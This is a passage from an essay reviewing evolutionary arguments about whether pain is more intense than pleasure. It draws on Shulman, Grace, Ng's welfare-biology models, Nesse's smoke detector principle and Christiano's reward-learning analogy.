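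Harrington (2026) also supports this view in *Evolution, Suffering, and the Moral Texture of Creation*, which describes suffering as often more intense and urgent than pleasure. He explains this by saying that missing a real threat may be catastrophic, whereas a false alarm usually does little harm. This is a good reason for animals to react to slight signs of danger, but the feelings involved need not be intense. An animal could startle at every rustle in the grass and feel only mild unease each time.

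### The argument in premises

Put together from its various versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A single event, such as a deadly injury, can within moments cost an animal all the offspring it could still expect to have, which biologists call its residual reproductive value.
2. No good event of similar length adds nearly as many offspring.
3. Natural selection therefore favours animals that put more effort into escaping the worst events than into securing the best ones.
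4. The intensity of a feeling corresponds to the effort it motivates, and so to the fitness at stake.
5. The worst pains are therefore more intense than the best pleasures.

The second premise depends on what counts as a good event, and the blog post *Why would evolution favor more bad?* objects that escaping from danger is as good as the danger was bad. But the fourth premise matters most, because it connects fitness to feeling. The first three concern only numbers of offspring and behaviour, and someone could accept all three for an animal that feels nothing.

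Shulman and Bostrom state the fourth premise most explicitly, as a condition. Their argument applies "insofar as" the intensity of pleasures and pains corresponds to the strength of behavioural responses. If it does, they say, evolution should adjust feelings until animals put in roughly the effort that maximises their fitness. In an earlier post, Shulman leaves this premise unstated and argues directly from the reproductive loss caused by death to the pain of deadly injury.

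The need to compare options offers some support for this premise. Suppose a fire reaches a hungry animal while it is eating, and the animal decides what to do by weighing the pleasure of the food against the pain of the heat. If the pleasure is stronger, the animal stays and burns. To escape, it needs to feel pleasure and pain on a common scale, and the pain has to be stronger. Veit (2025) makes a related suggestion in a footnote to *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*. He thinks negative feelings are probably more important in evolution because they help animals avoid harm, but that animals plausibly also need positive feelings to weigh risks against rewards.

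This supports the premise only if animals decide by comparing their feelings. Even then, the pain of the fire only has to exceed the pleasure of that meal. An animal that always acted on the stronger of two feelings would leave the fire whether the pain was twice or a hundred times as strong as the pleasure. So the comparison gives a reason to expect feelings to rank events in the right order, but not to expect their intensities to match the number of offspring at stake.

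Baumeister and colleagues present the lives of people born unable to feel pain as an indication of what would happen if bad were not stronger than good. Children with this condition reportedly bite off their fingers or tongues and burn themselves badly on hot surfaces. One person with the condition did not feel a ruptured appendix and so failed to seek treatment in time. These cases show that pain protects people from injury, which is a serious point in favour of the view. But they do not show how much stronger than pleasure pain has to be, because these people feel no pain at all. Someone whose worst pain was as intense as her best pleasure might still pull her hand off a stove.

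A similar difficulty arose in the comments on Shulman's post, where a reader named Gwern pointed out that it is easy to produce horrific pain by stimulating nerves in the body, and seemingly hard to produce pleasure. Shulman answered that an organism can detect damage at a particular spot, through pressure or heat, but has more trouble identifying good things. Selection would therefore favour more direct connections between certain nerves and pain. This plausibly explains why pain is easier to trigger, but it would hold even if pain and pleasure were equally intense once triggered.

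### Large losses and multiplied losses

Most of these arguments depend on how large the loss from dying is. Shulman and Tomasik compare the offspring that an animal loses by dying with the offspring that it gains from a meal or a mating. Neither mentions a geometric mean, and their comparison needs only addition and subtraction, unlike a version of the view based on the mathematics of the previous two sections.

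Unlike the geometric mean, the simpler version gives no special weight to finality. Death matters because the animal leaves many fewer offspring. An injury that left it alive but permanently sterile would prevent as many future offspring as death, although the animal could still care for those already born. Small risks of death can also be worth taking. If an animal can expect two more offspring, a 1% risk of death reduces that number by 0.02 on average, so it should accept the risk for a mating worth 0.05 offspring. Under the geometric mean, any chance of zero fitness outweighs every finite gain.

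The simpler version also does not make losses weigh more than equal gains. If intensity corresponds to the number of offspring at stake, losing half an expected offspring should feel as bad as gaining half of one feels good. Pains would reach greater extremes only because an animal can lose more at once than it can gain. So Shulman's argument may explain why being burned feels worse than orgasm feels good, but it does not explain why people mind losing $50 more than they enjoy gaining $50. The logarithmic curve of long-run growth does make losses count for more, but the difference is tiny for a sum as small as $50.

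Baumeister and colleagues come closest to an argument from multiplication. They observe that a person is alive after several years only by surviving every single day, and that no good day, however good, can make up for failing to survive another. In mathematical terms, the chance of surviving a year is the product of the chances of surviving each of its days. If the risk of death is 0.1% a day, that chance is

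$$0.999^{365} \approx 0.694.$$

Making one day perfectly safe raises the overall chance of survival only from 69.4% to 69.5%, but making death certain on one day reduces it to zero. The effects differ so much because a day's chance of survival can't exceed 100%, so a day that is already quite safe can become only slightly safer but much more dangerous.

Baumeister and colleagues argue that a person dies if the heart alone stops working, and a social group can die from lack of water even if it has plenty of food, but no single working organ or success guarantees survival. They infer that people who took extreme risks for very good outcomes would often have died before reproducing, so natural selection would have made consistency a high priority.

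Their product covers the days of one life, whereas the geometric mean covers the generations of a lineage, which can continue after any one carrier dies. The product also leaves out reproduction. A good day cannot raise the chance of survival above 100%, but it can increase the number of offspring, which has no such limit. The argument is a strong explanation of why people avoid mortal danger, but it still needs the fourth premise to explain the intensity of pain.

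### Could winning big matter as much as dying?

One objection to the second premise is that a man who gains great power may have dozens of children, so great success may raise his number of children by more than an early death would lower it. If a man who would otherwise have two more surviving children seizes power and has 50, he gains 48 children, whereas dying would have reduced his total by two.

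In the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply, Magnus Vinding criticises how Shulman and others use the asymmetry, but he does not find this objection wholly convincing. A man has many children over a long time and through continual effort, whereas he can lose everything in one event. If the ruler has his 50 children over 25 years, no single mating adds more than a small fraction of that total, but if he dies on his first day in power, he loses all 50. The chance of having many children therefore makes an early death a greater loss. Vinding concludes that, from moment to moment, avoiding the worst outcomes probably mattered more to human ancestors than attaining the best.

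The reply works well for matings, the comparison Shulman makes, but less well for the event that brings a man to power. If a single fight decides who rules, the winner gains 48 expected children in a few minutes, while the other man loses at most two. The fourth premise then implies that the good feeling of winning such a fight should be far more intense than the bad feeling of being close to death. Defenders of the view can answer that such fights are rare, that a victor must keep winning to hold his position, and that pregnancy limits how many offspring any victory could bring a female mammal. These answers are reasonable, but they make the size of the asymmetry depend on the species, the sex and the way of life. Vinding himself acknowledges counterarguments that limit its size.

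### What the asymmetry implies about pleasure

Those who accept the evolutionary explanation draw different conclusions from it. Shulman regards the asymmetry as a local product of evolution, and he expects pain and pleasure to take equal resources to produce in minds that evolution did not shape. He also sees no problem with the idea of pleasures much more intense than any people now feel. People's experience may therefore mislead them about what is possible, because they know intense pain better than equally intense pleasure.

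Tomasik largely agrees about what is possible. He finds that most components of suffering, including detection by the senses, learning, memory and planning, have a counterpart in happiness. For example, pain makes an animal try to end its situation, while pleasure makes it try to continue it. Hormones and other bodily changes are less clearly symmetrical, because the effects of stress are not obviously the reverse of the effects of pleasure. But he argues that preventing extreme suffering is morally more urgent than creating happiness, even if the two are equally intense. He still holds this conviction, although he grants that evolution probably gave him it too.

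Vinding questions the positive side of the comparison. He suggests that desires and felt needs may drive both the avoidance of danger and the search for a mate. The desire to escape from a fire may feel stronger than the desire for a good partner, so bad events could still produce the more intense feelings. But satisfying either desire would relieve a need without necessarily producing positive pleasure. He also cites an Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that view is right, the fifth premise compares the worst pains with something that does not exist on the same scale.

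Even people who reject the Epicurean view need a way to compare the intensities of pleasure and pain. Knutsson asks what would count as one unit of each, and likens the problem to asking whether fear is more energy-efficient than pride. Shulman proposes using data such as people's judgements and choices, which would include the refusal to trade minutes of torture for minutes of joy. Tomasik warns that choices can be poor evidence of feeling. Some people inject drugs with needles that may carry HIV, but this does not mean the pleasure of the drug exceeds all the suffering they can expect as a result.

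## The view that the mathematics explains only caution

If choices can be poor evidence of feelings, an explanation of cautious choices may not explain feelings. On this second view, selection for lower variance, or simply against early death, favours whatever makes an organism behave cautiously. Intense pain might do that, but so might many other things, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect pain in particular.

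### Caution without a nervous system

Biologists already describe some plants as cautious, and few readers would take this to mean that the plants feel anxious. *The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* reports that about 40% of a desert shrub's seedlings emerged in spring and another 7% in late summer or early autumn. It calls the late emergence a "cautious" strategy, because unpredictable spring winds can bury the early seedlings or erode the sand around them. *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* describes a plant that would "always play it safe" by producing fewer seeds of higher quality.

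In some plants, botanists can also trace what produces the caution. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (Abley, Goswami and Locke, 2024) reviews the case of thale cress, a small weed. The hormone abscisic acid inhibits germination in its seeds, and another hormone, gibberellic acid, promotes it. A high level of either hormone keeps the other's level low. Moisture and other conditions shift the balance, but even nearly identical seeds from one pod can germinate on different days.

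Abley and colleagues compared lines of thale cress that germinate almost all at once with lines that germinate over a longer period. They heated seeds and seedlings to about 49°C for half an hour, which kills seedlings but does not harm ungerminated seeds. When the heat came five or eight days after sowing, a larger share of the plants survived in the variable lines. Most seeds of the uniform lines had germinated before day five, so the heat tended to kill them. The test shows how variable germination can protect a lineage, though Abley and colleagues note that proving it evolved for this purpose would take evidence from natural populations.

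Organisms much simpler than plants also hedge. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, found that genetically identical cells of one alga take either a mobile or a non-mobile form and can switch between them. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* applies the same idea to immune defences, which usually work without the animal noticing, even in animals that have feelings.

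Seeds and cells show caution without feelings, but selection for caution could still have shaped feelings in animals that have them. Selection for faster swimming shaped the fins of fish, even though bacteria swim without fins. A defender of the first view can therefore accept everything botanists say about seeds and reply that pain is how mammals avoid fire. The second view also needs arguments about animals that can feel.

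### The missing reference point

The researcher Katja Grace offers one such argument. She grants that the first view is intuitive, since many things take a long time to build and collapse when one part is removed. But she argues that an animal that meets a snake faces two outcomes, and escaping is better than being bitten by exactly as much as being bitten is worse than escaping. Calling the bite terrible and the escape merely neutral requires a default to measure from, and Grace asks where that default comes from.

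Suppose an animal can expect two more offspring if it avoids a snake and one if it is bitten. If the baseline is two, the bite is a loss of one and the escape is neutral, but if the baseline is one, the escape is a gain of one and the bite is neutral. Natural selection favours avoiding the snake equally strongly either way, because the strength of selection depends only on the difference between the two outcomes.

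The same is true of long-run growth, because which of two genotypes prevails depends only on the difference between their growth rates. Fitness does have an absolute zero, which is having no offspring, but measuring from there would make every other outcome a gain.

Grace's best guess is that the default is something like expectation, or business as usual. In that case, good and bad should roughly cancel. If the animal in the example has a 1% chance of being bitten, it expects 1.99 offspring. A bite is then 0.99 below expectation and an escape 0.01 above it. Over a hundred such encounters with one bite, the total is

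$$99 \times 0.01 - 1 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

This arithmetic undermines the claim that bad feelings dominate a typical life, which is Grace's target. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the worst feelings are more intense than the best ones. If feelings match departures from expectation, the bite feels 99 times as intense as the escape, because it is both harmful and unexpected. An equally large and equally rare gain would feel just as intensely good, so the worst pains exceed the best pleasures only if large gains are rarer than large losses.

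The cancellation also depends on measuring feelings and expectations on the same scale. Suppose an animal expects two offspring and is equally likely to end up with one or three. If feelings follow the logarithm, the bad outcome counts for $\ln(1/2) \approx -0.69$ and the good one for $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$, so the average is negative. The mathematics of multiplication could therefore make bad feelings outweigh good ones, but only with the further assumption that feelings follow the logarithm while expectations do not.

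Grace has doubts of her own, because feelings don't seem to adjust much to a person's expectations. A visit to the dentist can be traumatic even if the patient has expected it for months and it goes better than feared. She suggests that the default may instead be fairly stable and date from the environment in which humans evolved. Since then, people have mostly changed their surroundings in ways they like, with longer lives and less hard labour, so she would expect human feelings now to be positive on balance and animal feelings to be roughly neutral.

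Grace also wonders whether pleasure and pain seem closely matched only because people are bad at comparing them. And the balance might hold only for animals that survive, while offspring that die soon after birth suffer with nothing to offset it. This is a serious gap, because in many species most of the young die early. She thinks it is hard to give a firm answer.

### Cautious choices and accurate beliefs

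Psychologists have had a similar dispute about beliefs. Error management theory holds that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, natural selection favours making the less harmful mistake more often. Its proponents use it to explain why people hold biased beliefs. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that the difference in harm justifies biased behaviour, which is possible without biased beliefs.

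A walker sees something long, dark and thin on a forest path, an example that Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, use. It is a snake with probability $p$ and otherwise a stick. Treating a snake as a stick costs her $L$, and treating a stick as a snake costs her a detour, $D$. The detour is the better choice on average if $pL > (1-p)D$, which means

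$$p > \frac{1}{1+z}, \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{L}{D}.$$

If the bite is 99 times as bad as the detour, she should step around anything with more than a 1% chance of being a snake. If 2% of such objects are snakes, and she knows this, she will walk around all of them, and 98% of her detours will be unnecessary. Her beliefs are accurate, even though her behaviour may look like an irrational fear of sticks. McKay and Efferson use the same percentages for a man who approaches every woman he meets, although he knows that nearly all will reject him.

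Most of the fall in the threshold occurs while $z$ is small. As $z$ rises from 1 to 3, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%, but raising $z$ from 3 to 99 lowers it by only another 24 percentage points. An animal that runs from almost every rustle may therefore treat a predator as only twenty times worse than an interrupted meal, even if the true ratio in lost offspring is in the thousands.

An observer who sees only a person's behaviour cannot work out the thinking behind it, which McKay and Efferson call "radically underdetermined". In their fuller model, a person becomes more cautious by raising her estimate of the danger, of the chance that the two mistakes do unequal harm, or of how unequal the harm is. One of these estimates can even fall if the others rise enough. They make the same point about coughing. People often cough when nothing threatens their lungs, because a cough does little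 harm and disease does much more, but this doesn't mean that the body misjudges the threat.

McKay and Efferson don't rule out useful biases in belief. Someone who hears an object approaching does best to estimate its arrival accurately and get ready early. But if accurate estimates demand too much of the brain, guessing too early is better than guessing too late. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues also distinguish biases in thinking from biases in outcomes, and hold that biases in thinking can be optimal although biases in outcomes are not. They suggest that a theory of such biases may need to explain how the mechanisms behind behaviour constrain what can evolve.

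Evidence that evolution favoured false beliefs for their own sake is limited. McKay and Dennett surveyed a range of candidates and concluded that only positive illusions qualified. They excluded cautious policies that don't commit a person to any belief. In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, unequal costs changed people's choices, but a cue meant to activate an evolved bias towards detecting other agents had no detectable effect. This was one cue in one experiment, and their model suggests that the effects of a biased belief may be hard to detect even where the bias exists.

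### From beliefs to feelings

Part of this argument applies to feelings. Someone who sees only that an animal fled from a rustle cannot tell whether the cause was intense fear, mild fear with a low threshold, weak interest in the food it was leaving, or habit.

Feelings are in one respect even harder to infer than beliefs. A belief can be compared with the evidence for it, and McKay and Efferson describe experiments that would expose a biased one. For example, a researcher could alternate between a coin that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails. Someone who wrongly expected streaks would keep losing money, while someone who learned from the results would not. Marshall and colleagues already see a difficulty in studying biases that people experience subjectively. Pain presents the same difficulty, and there is also no equivalent standard for how much a burn should hurt.

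But the parallel fails. The walker's beliefs can stay accurate because the severe harm of a bite enters her decision separately, as the value $L$. In an animal, a negative feeling may represent this value. If the walker's dread of snakes does so, then McKay and Efferson's argument implies that the asymmetry is in her feelings rather than her beliefs.

So research on bias supports the second view less than it first seems to. It does show that the asymmetry in feeling could be modest. The walker's choice depends on the ratio of $L$ to $D$, so a mild dread of snakes and a very mild dislike of detours could guide her as well as terror and strong irritation, as long as nothing else competes with them.

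### Could degrees of well-being replace pain?

The philosopher David Pearce goes further and proposes that biotechnology could eventually replace suffering with gradients of well-being. People and animals would always feel good, and differences in how good they felt would guide their behaviour. On an invented scale where every value above zero is pleasant, an animal might feel 10 beside a fire and 60 while resting elsewhere. It would leave the fire to feel better, without ever feeling bad. If such an animal is possible, selection for caution does not by itself require any negative feeling.

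Brian Tomasik discusses this idea, under the name "gradients of bliss", in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He cites an interview in which Pearce points out that some people are severely depressed all their lives while others are almost always cheerful. Tomasik adds that people with very different usual moods can generally hold down jobs and take part in society, which is some evidence that competent behaviour is compatible with a wide range of feelings. However, this evidence concerns everyday mood. Really severe pain most needs explaining, and Tomasik allows that even people close to gradients of bliss would have exceptions for it.

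Tomasik also quotes Len Schubert, who imagined trying to build a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys caring for an injured leg, it will try to get injured, and if it enjoys narrow escapes, it will look for danger. If it feels happier the safer it is, it may neglect an accidental injury. The remaining option is to raise every feeling by the same amount until none is negative. But if the robot still yelled for help and struggled to protect its leg, it would be behaving as if it suffered, and Schubert doubts that the pain would really be gone.

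Tomasik agrees because he is a functionalist, who thinks that what a mental state feels like depends on what it does. Adding a constant to a robot's internal numbers doesn't affect how it works, so a functionalist would conclude that the robot feels the same as before. Pearce's proposal would then require a mind that works differently, and Tomasik thinks some systems in any functioning civilisation will probably always respond to bad news much as animals in pain do.

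This limits the second view without refuting it. If functionalism is true, feelings cannot vary independently of everything else in the brain, but they can still vary between brains that produce similar behaviour in different ways. Tomasik gives the example of a teacher who wants his students to do well in mathematics and can either entertain them or threaten to fail them. Their test results might be similar either way, but their experiences would differ.

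### Why animals might have both pleasure and pain

Tomasik considers several reasons why animals have both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, though he says he remains very confused about the question. One is that having both is simpler. An animal needs to avoid a few specific things, such as fire, and to seek a few others, such as food. Making fire painful is simpler than making everything except fire pleasant, and making food pleasant is simpler than making everything else unpleasant. Tomasik notes that hunger fits this explanation poorly, because it makes almost everything except eating uncomfortable.

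Another reason concerns learning. In early experiments, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. This may be because, with only two options, learning that one is wrong also reveals which is right. With four options, ruling one out leaves three, and a study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. Negative signals can therefore be especially informative in some situations, but they don't have to be intense to be informative.

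Tomasik's idea that pain prompts a change of course is also hard to apply to a patient who sits still through a painful dental cleaning. She does not change course, though she presumably still wishes the cleaning would stop. Among the explanations he finds most plausible is that brains have separate systems for reward and punishment. A nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so a single system could signal bad news by slowing down only if it fired constantly, which would use energy. In crickets, octopamine carries the reward signal and dopamine the punishment signal. Separate systems could explain why pleasure and pain feel like different things, but not why one would reach greater extremes than the other.

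His remarks on dying bear more directly on intensity. Burning to death feels much worse than freezing, and freezing feels much worse than a heart attack during sleep, yet an animal loses roughly the same number of future offspring in all three cases. People can suffocate painlessly in nitrogen, but burrowing mammals, whose ancestors more often ran out of oxygen, find this painful. If the intensity of pain simply matched how much reproduction an animal stood to lose, these differences should not exist.

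Tomasik's explanation is that most pain evolved to prevent particular kinds of damage, and fire does more damage per second than cold. This agrees with the version of the first view in which Shulman and Bostrom measure stakes second by second. He adds that there was no selection pressure to reduce the pain of fire once the burns were fatal. So the examples count against a general link between pain and the finality of death, but they are compatible with a link between pain and harm that an animal can still escape.

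### The reply that animals act through feelings

Supporters of the first view can reply that animals, unlike seeds, act through their feelings, so selection on their behaviour also acts on their feelings. *The evolutionary origins and significance of drug addiction* says that mammals are driven to escape danger because they can feel negative emotions, and notes that people who cannot feel pain often die young. *Understanding Emotions* adds that evolution favoured emotions over reflexes because emotions dealt better with a constantly changing environment. A reflex ties one response to one stimulus, while a frightened animal can run, hide or freeze depending on where it is.

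This reply is strong, because if fear is what makes a mouse run, a mutation that makes mice run sooner may well do it by changing their fear. Defenders of the second view then can't assume that feelings could be good or bad to any degree. A mouse that enjoyed being near cats as much as it enjoyed eating would not live long, unless something else in its brain kept it away from them.

The reply assumes, however, that the unpleasant experience itself drives the behaviour, and biologists often use the word "emotion" for something less. *A Model for Basic Emotions Using Observations of Behavior in Drosophila*, a paper on fruit flies, describes an invertebrate's emotion as just an internal state that includes a tendency towards some behaviour, and acknowledges that researchers have no access to animals' subjective experiences. Selection for faster escape certainly acts on internal states in this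 sense. But escape behaviour cannot show how those states relate to experience, or therefore whether selection also makes the experience more unpleasant. A functionalist would expect a close relation, but even then the experience would depend on the details of the state as well as the behaviour it causes.

The reply also assumes that more caution requires more intense feelings. Selection could instead make fear start earlier, last longer or respond to fainter signs. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* traces anxiety, fear and panic to defences against predators, and orders these defences by how close the threat is, from a possible predator to physical contact with one. Much of the caution that keeps an animal alive occurs in the early stages, when it avoids places where a predator might be. Selection for avoiding predators could therefore make animals uneasy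 more often without making their most intense fear stronger.

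## The view that the cost and reliability of signals set their intensity

If selection can make fear start earlier without making it stronger, something else must determine its strength. On the third view, feelings are signals that guide an animal's choices, and their intensity depends on a signal's cost to the animal and how reliably it produces the right behaviour. Supporters can accept that animals evolved to feel intense pain, but they don't attribute that intensity to the geometric mean, because it ranks patterns of reproduction and contains no term for the strength of a feeling.

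### Feelings as an expense

In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Ng (1995) models the strength of feelings as a variable. Ng argues that genes cannot specify the best response to every situation a complex animal will meet, so the animal has to choose for itself, and rewards and penalties keep its choices in line with its fitness. Pleasure alone could in principle do this, as in Pearce's proposal, if eating felt very good and starving felt slightly good. But Ng argues that feelings use energy and tissue, and that keeping an animal neutral most of the time, rewarding success and penalising failure uses less of both than providing twice as much pleasure.

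In the model, an animal either succeeds, by surviving to mate, or fails. Let $E$ be the enjoyment of one successful animal and $S$ the suffering of one failing animal, and let $C_E$ and $C_S$ be the resources that these feelings use. Ng assumes that enjoyment and suffering cost about the same to produce, and that each extra unit of feeling costs more than the last. A curve of feeling against cost therefore rises but gradually flattens, which mathematicians call concave. The gap between success and failure, $E + S$, is what motivates the animal. If $n$ animals fail for each one that succeeds, the best design for a given amount of resources maximises

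$$E(C_E) + S(C_S) \quad \text{while} \quad C_E + nC_S \text{ stays constant.}$$

Suppose a mutation takes one small unit of resources away from the enjoyment of the successful animal and divides it among the $n$ failing ones. Enjoyment falls by the slope of its curve, $E'$, and the suffering of each failing animal rises by $S'/n$. At the best division, neither this change nor its reverse would widen the gap, so

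$$nE' = S'.$$

When failures outnumber successes, $S'$ must be larger than $E'$. Both curves are steepest at low cost, so $C_S$ must be smaller than $C_E$, and each failure causes less suffering than each success causes enjoyment. Ng calls this a kind of fairness between species, because animals with poor prospects suffer less from each failure relative to their enjoyment of each success.

In this model, rarer misfortunes get stronger signals, which makes it harder to infer extreme suffering from the frequency of early death.

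### A mistake in the sum

Ng also concluded that total suffering in nature exceeds total enjoyment, and named this the Buddhist Premise. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, and in a stable population nearly all the young must die before they breed. Ng thought that each animal that fails to breed suffers less than a successful one enjoys, but that the failures are numerous enough for total suffering to be greater, so that $nS > E$. Ng based this inequality on a graph.

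Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that the inequality does not follow. At the best division, $n = S'/E'$, so total suffering is larger only if

$$S\,S' > E\,E'.$$

Each side is half the slope of a squared curve, since the slope of $S^2$ is $2SS'$. If the two curves are identical and $C_S$ is smaller than $C_E$, the inequality must hold when the square of the curve also flattens. Ng had required only the weaker condition that the curve itself flatten.

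The difference can reverse the conclusion. The table shows three curves that all meet Ng's original condition, for a species with eight failures per success.

| How feeling grows with cost | Enjoyment of one success ÷ suffering of one failure | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| As the fourth root of cost | 2 | 4 |
| As the square root of cost | 8 | 1 |
| As cost to the power 3/4 | 512 | 1/64 |

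Nobody has measured which curve is right for any animal. Groff and Ng try a logarithmic curve, by analogy with the Weber–Fechner law, and find that whether suffering exceeds enjoyment still depends on how many resources the animals can use. If there are nine failures per success and feeling equals $\ln(C+1)$, an average of one unit of resources per animal gives total enjoyment of 2.3 and total suffering of 0.9. With an average of four units, enjoyment is 3.2 and suffering is 9.2. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff calls this an "anything goes" result.

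The correction affects only the totals. The individual comparison, in which rarer outcomes get stronger feelings, survives it.

### Why rare events might get strong signals

Ng's successes and failures are whole lives, while most arguments about the intensity of pain concern single events. The blogger bshlgrs applies the same reasoning to days. The owner of a robot that collects rubbish rewards it with chocolates and punishes it with pieces of coal, each costing $1. One piece of coal is as bad for the robot as one chocolate is good. Each day the robot brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces of rubbish. Over three days, one with each outcome, giving a chocolate for every piece of rubbish would cost $34. Giving chocolates only for pieces above 10 would cost $4. Treating 11 as neutral, with one piece of coal for 10 and two chocolates for 13, would cost $3. The differences between the outcomes are the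 same in all three schemes, so the robot learns the same lesson. The cheapest neutral point is the median outcome.

This gives a reason for having a zero point at all, which the mathematics of long-run growth doesn't provide. It also applies to disasters. Suppose the robot brings home 10 pieces on 99 days and none on the hundredth. The neutral point that uses the fewest resources depends on how fast the resources needed for a signal rise with its size.

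| Cost rises with | Signal on an ordinary day | Signal on the disaster day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal's size | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Its square | +0.1 | −9.9 | 0 |
| Its cube | +0.91 | −9.09 | +0.81 |

The middle row has the same balance as Grace's calculation about the snake, so the cancellation she found is one of several possible results. The square is also the dividing line in Groff and Ng's condition. Whether the average life is good or bad depends on the row, but the disaster has by far the strongest signal in all of them, because a strong signal uses few resources overall if it is seldom needed.

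An equally rare windfall of ten extra pieces would produce an equally strong positive signal. The account therefore explains an asymmetry between pain and pleasure only if large sudden losses are more common than large sudden gains, which Shulman's argument also requires. Groff and Ng add a similar assumption in a footnote on loss aversion. They argue that suffering may take no more or less to produce than enjoyment, but that animals should still be more averse to losses, because in the wild a loss more often brings a risk of starvation than an equal gain removes one.

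### Does selection really economise on suffering?

These models assume that enjoyment and suffering have a cost. In the talk, Groff explains that without this cost, the best design would have infinite enjoyment and infinite suffering. Groff uses "cost" to stand for many connected side effects, which could include distraction as well as energy use. Michelle Graham, a researcher who responded to the talk, doubted that evolution can optimise a single trait so neatly. She gave the example of the human spine, which is poorly suited to walking upright because people inherited it from ancestors that lived in trees.

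*Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, a February 2026 post by Lukas on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the inference that frequent and unavoidable suffering must be mild. Lukas calls this the "Evening Out Argument" and finds it plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for learning to protect a leg. Most baby sea turtles also die young, but a survivor may need its flippers for 50 to 80 years. Every turtle that breeds has survived for decades, partly because pain helped protect it. Lukas therefore sees no reason for hatchlings to feel less pain when a bird eats them.

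Defenders of Ng's model could answer that selection might delay strong pain until the dangerous stage has passed, but it is hard to see why it would. The model counts the energy that failing animals spend on suffering as a loss, but a hatchling being swallowed by a bird could not have used that energy to produce offspring. Only earlier disadvantages affect selection, such as the energy needed to grow the nerves or distraction during the run to the sea, and the survivors need the nerves anyway.

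Lukas's second objection concerns hunger and anxiety. An animal can learn from the pain of a burn, but hunger has to keep it looking for food now. An animal that got used to constant hunger would stop foraging, so we shouldn't expect hunger to fade just because it is frequent. The third objection is that some suffering serves no purpose. Arthritis in old age hardly affects reproduction, and a host can do nothing about many internal parasites. Preventing such pain might reduce fitness more than the pain itself does, in which case selection would not favor removing it.

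Research on pain supports part of this criticism. In *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, Nesse and Schulkin (2019) describe how repeated tissue damage lowers the threshold for pain and makes the pain harder to ignore. They argue that repeated damage can indicate inadequate protection, in which case more sensitivity is useful. If the Evening Out Argument applied within a single life, we would expect the opposite, though this evidence does not test differences between species. They also report that people who are very sensitive to heat may be fairly insensitive to pressure, which fits Lukas's suggestion that suffering has several controls that selection can adjust separately.

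In a comment below a summary of the 2019 paper, Groff agreed with Tomasik that arguments from models like these deserve "relatively low epistemic weight". The models are useful for showing which unknown quantities matter, but they give little evidence about how much a turtle suffers.

### How often an alarm sounds and how much it hurts

Nesse's smoke detector principle explains why pain often seems unnecessary. People tolerate a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because a false alarm is a nuisance, while a missed fire can kill them. Nesse and Schulkin apply the same reasoning to pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety. The best threshold for responding follows the same rule as the walker's choice between a detour and a possible snakebite.

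Suppose that an animal uses 1 unit of energy to pull its paw away from something sharp, and that this always prevents an injury that would use up 100 units. Pulling away is then worthwhile whenever the risk of injury is above 1%. If the risk is 2%, responding to 1,000 alarms uses 1,000 units and prevents 20 injuries that would have used up 2,000 in total, even though 980 of the alarms are false.

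Nesse and Schulkin offer the safety of painkillers as evidence. If most pain prevented serious harm, blocking it would usually be dangerous, but people can often take painkillers without ill effects. Exceptions include patients with osteoarthritis, who tend to damage their joints faster when they take anti-inflammatory drugs. The principle predicts such exceptions, since a small share of pains do warn of serious harm and the person can't tell which.

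The calculation determines how often the alarm should sound, and the result would be the same for a twinge and for agony if both made the animal pull away. Intensity affects the result only if it has a cost or makes the response more reliable. Suppose a stronger pain produces the same response but also distracts the animal from feeding, which costs 2 more units. Each alarm now costs 3 units, so 1,000 of them cost 3,000, which is more than the injuries they prevent. The stronger alarm is worth sounding only when the risk of injury exceeds 3%. So if intensity is costly, frequent, low-cost false alarms are a reason for pain to be mild.

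Nesse and Schulkin also write that more pain often does far less harm than too little pain. This is plausible where extra pain makes an animal rest an injured leg for longer, which helps the leg heal. But it is a claim about the effects of intensity, and the smoke detector principle doesn't establish it. Unlike selection for lower variance, the principle explains useless pain, and it applies even when every injury is minor and no lineage is in danger.

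### Pleasures that are too easy to get

The AI researcher Paul Christiano looks for an explanation of the asymmetry in how pleasure works. He considers a program that learns by trial and error to increase its reward. If the reward signal for some action is too low, the program avoids that action, which does little harm as long as it has other good options. If the signal is too high, the program keeps seeking out the action.

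The difference can be large even when an animal misjudges only one plant in 100. Suppose 99 of the plants are worth 5 units of food each and the last is worthless. If the animal wrongly finds one of the good plants disgusting, it eats the other 98 and loses nothing. If it wrongly finds the worthless plant twice as delicious as the rest, it eats nothing else and starves.

Christiano infers that selection has had to remove every way for animals to feel good without doing anything useful. Boredom, and people's dislike of pleasures that seem meaningless, may be general defences against this. Animals do not seek out ways to suffer, so there was no comparable pressure to stop them feeling bad in unusual circumstances. This would explain why people find it much easier to imagine or create terrible experiences than wonderful ones. Lukas similarly argues that an animal stuck in chronic pain can often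 still reproduce, whereas one stuck in chronic bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

The argument gives a reason for a limit on easily obtained pleasure, which the mathematics of lineages cannot, and it doesn't depend on variance. It also fits the evidence from drugs and refined sugar, which are too recent for selection to have limited the pleasure they give. But it assumes that the animal has good alternatives. If only one plant in 100 were nourishing, finding that plant disgusting would be fatal too. Several readers raised versions of this objection, and one pointed out that when there are few ways to succeed, errors in both directions do harm.

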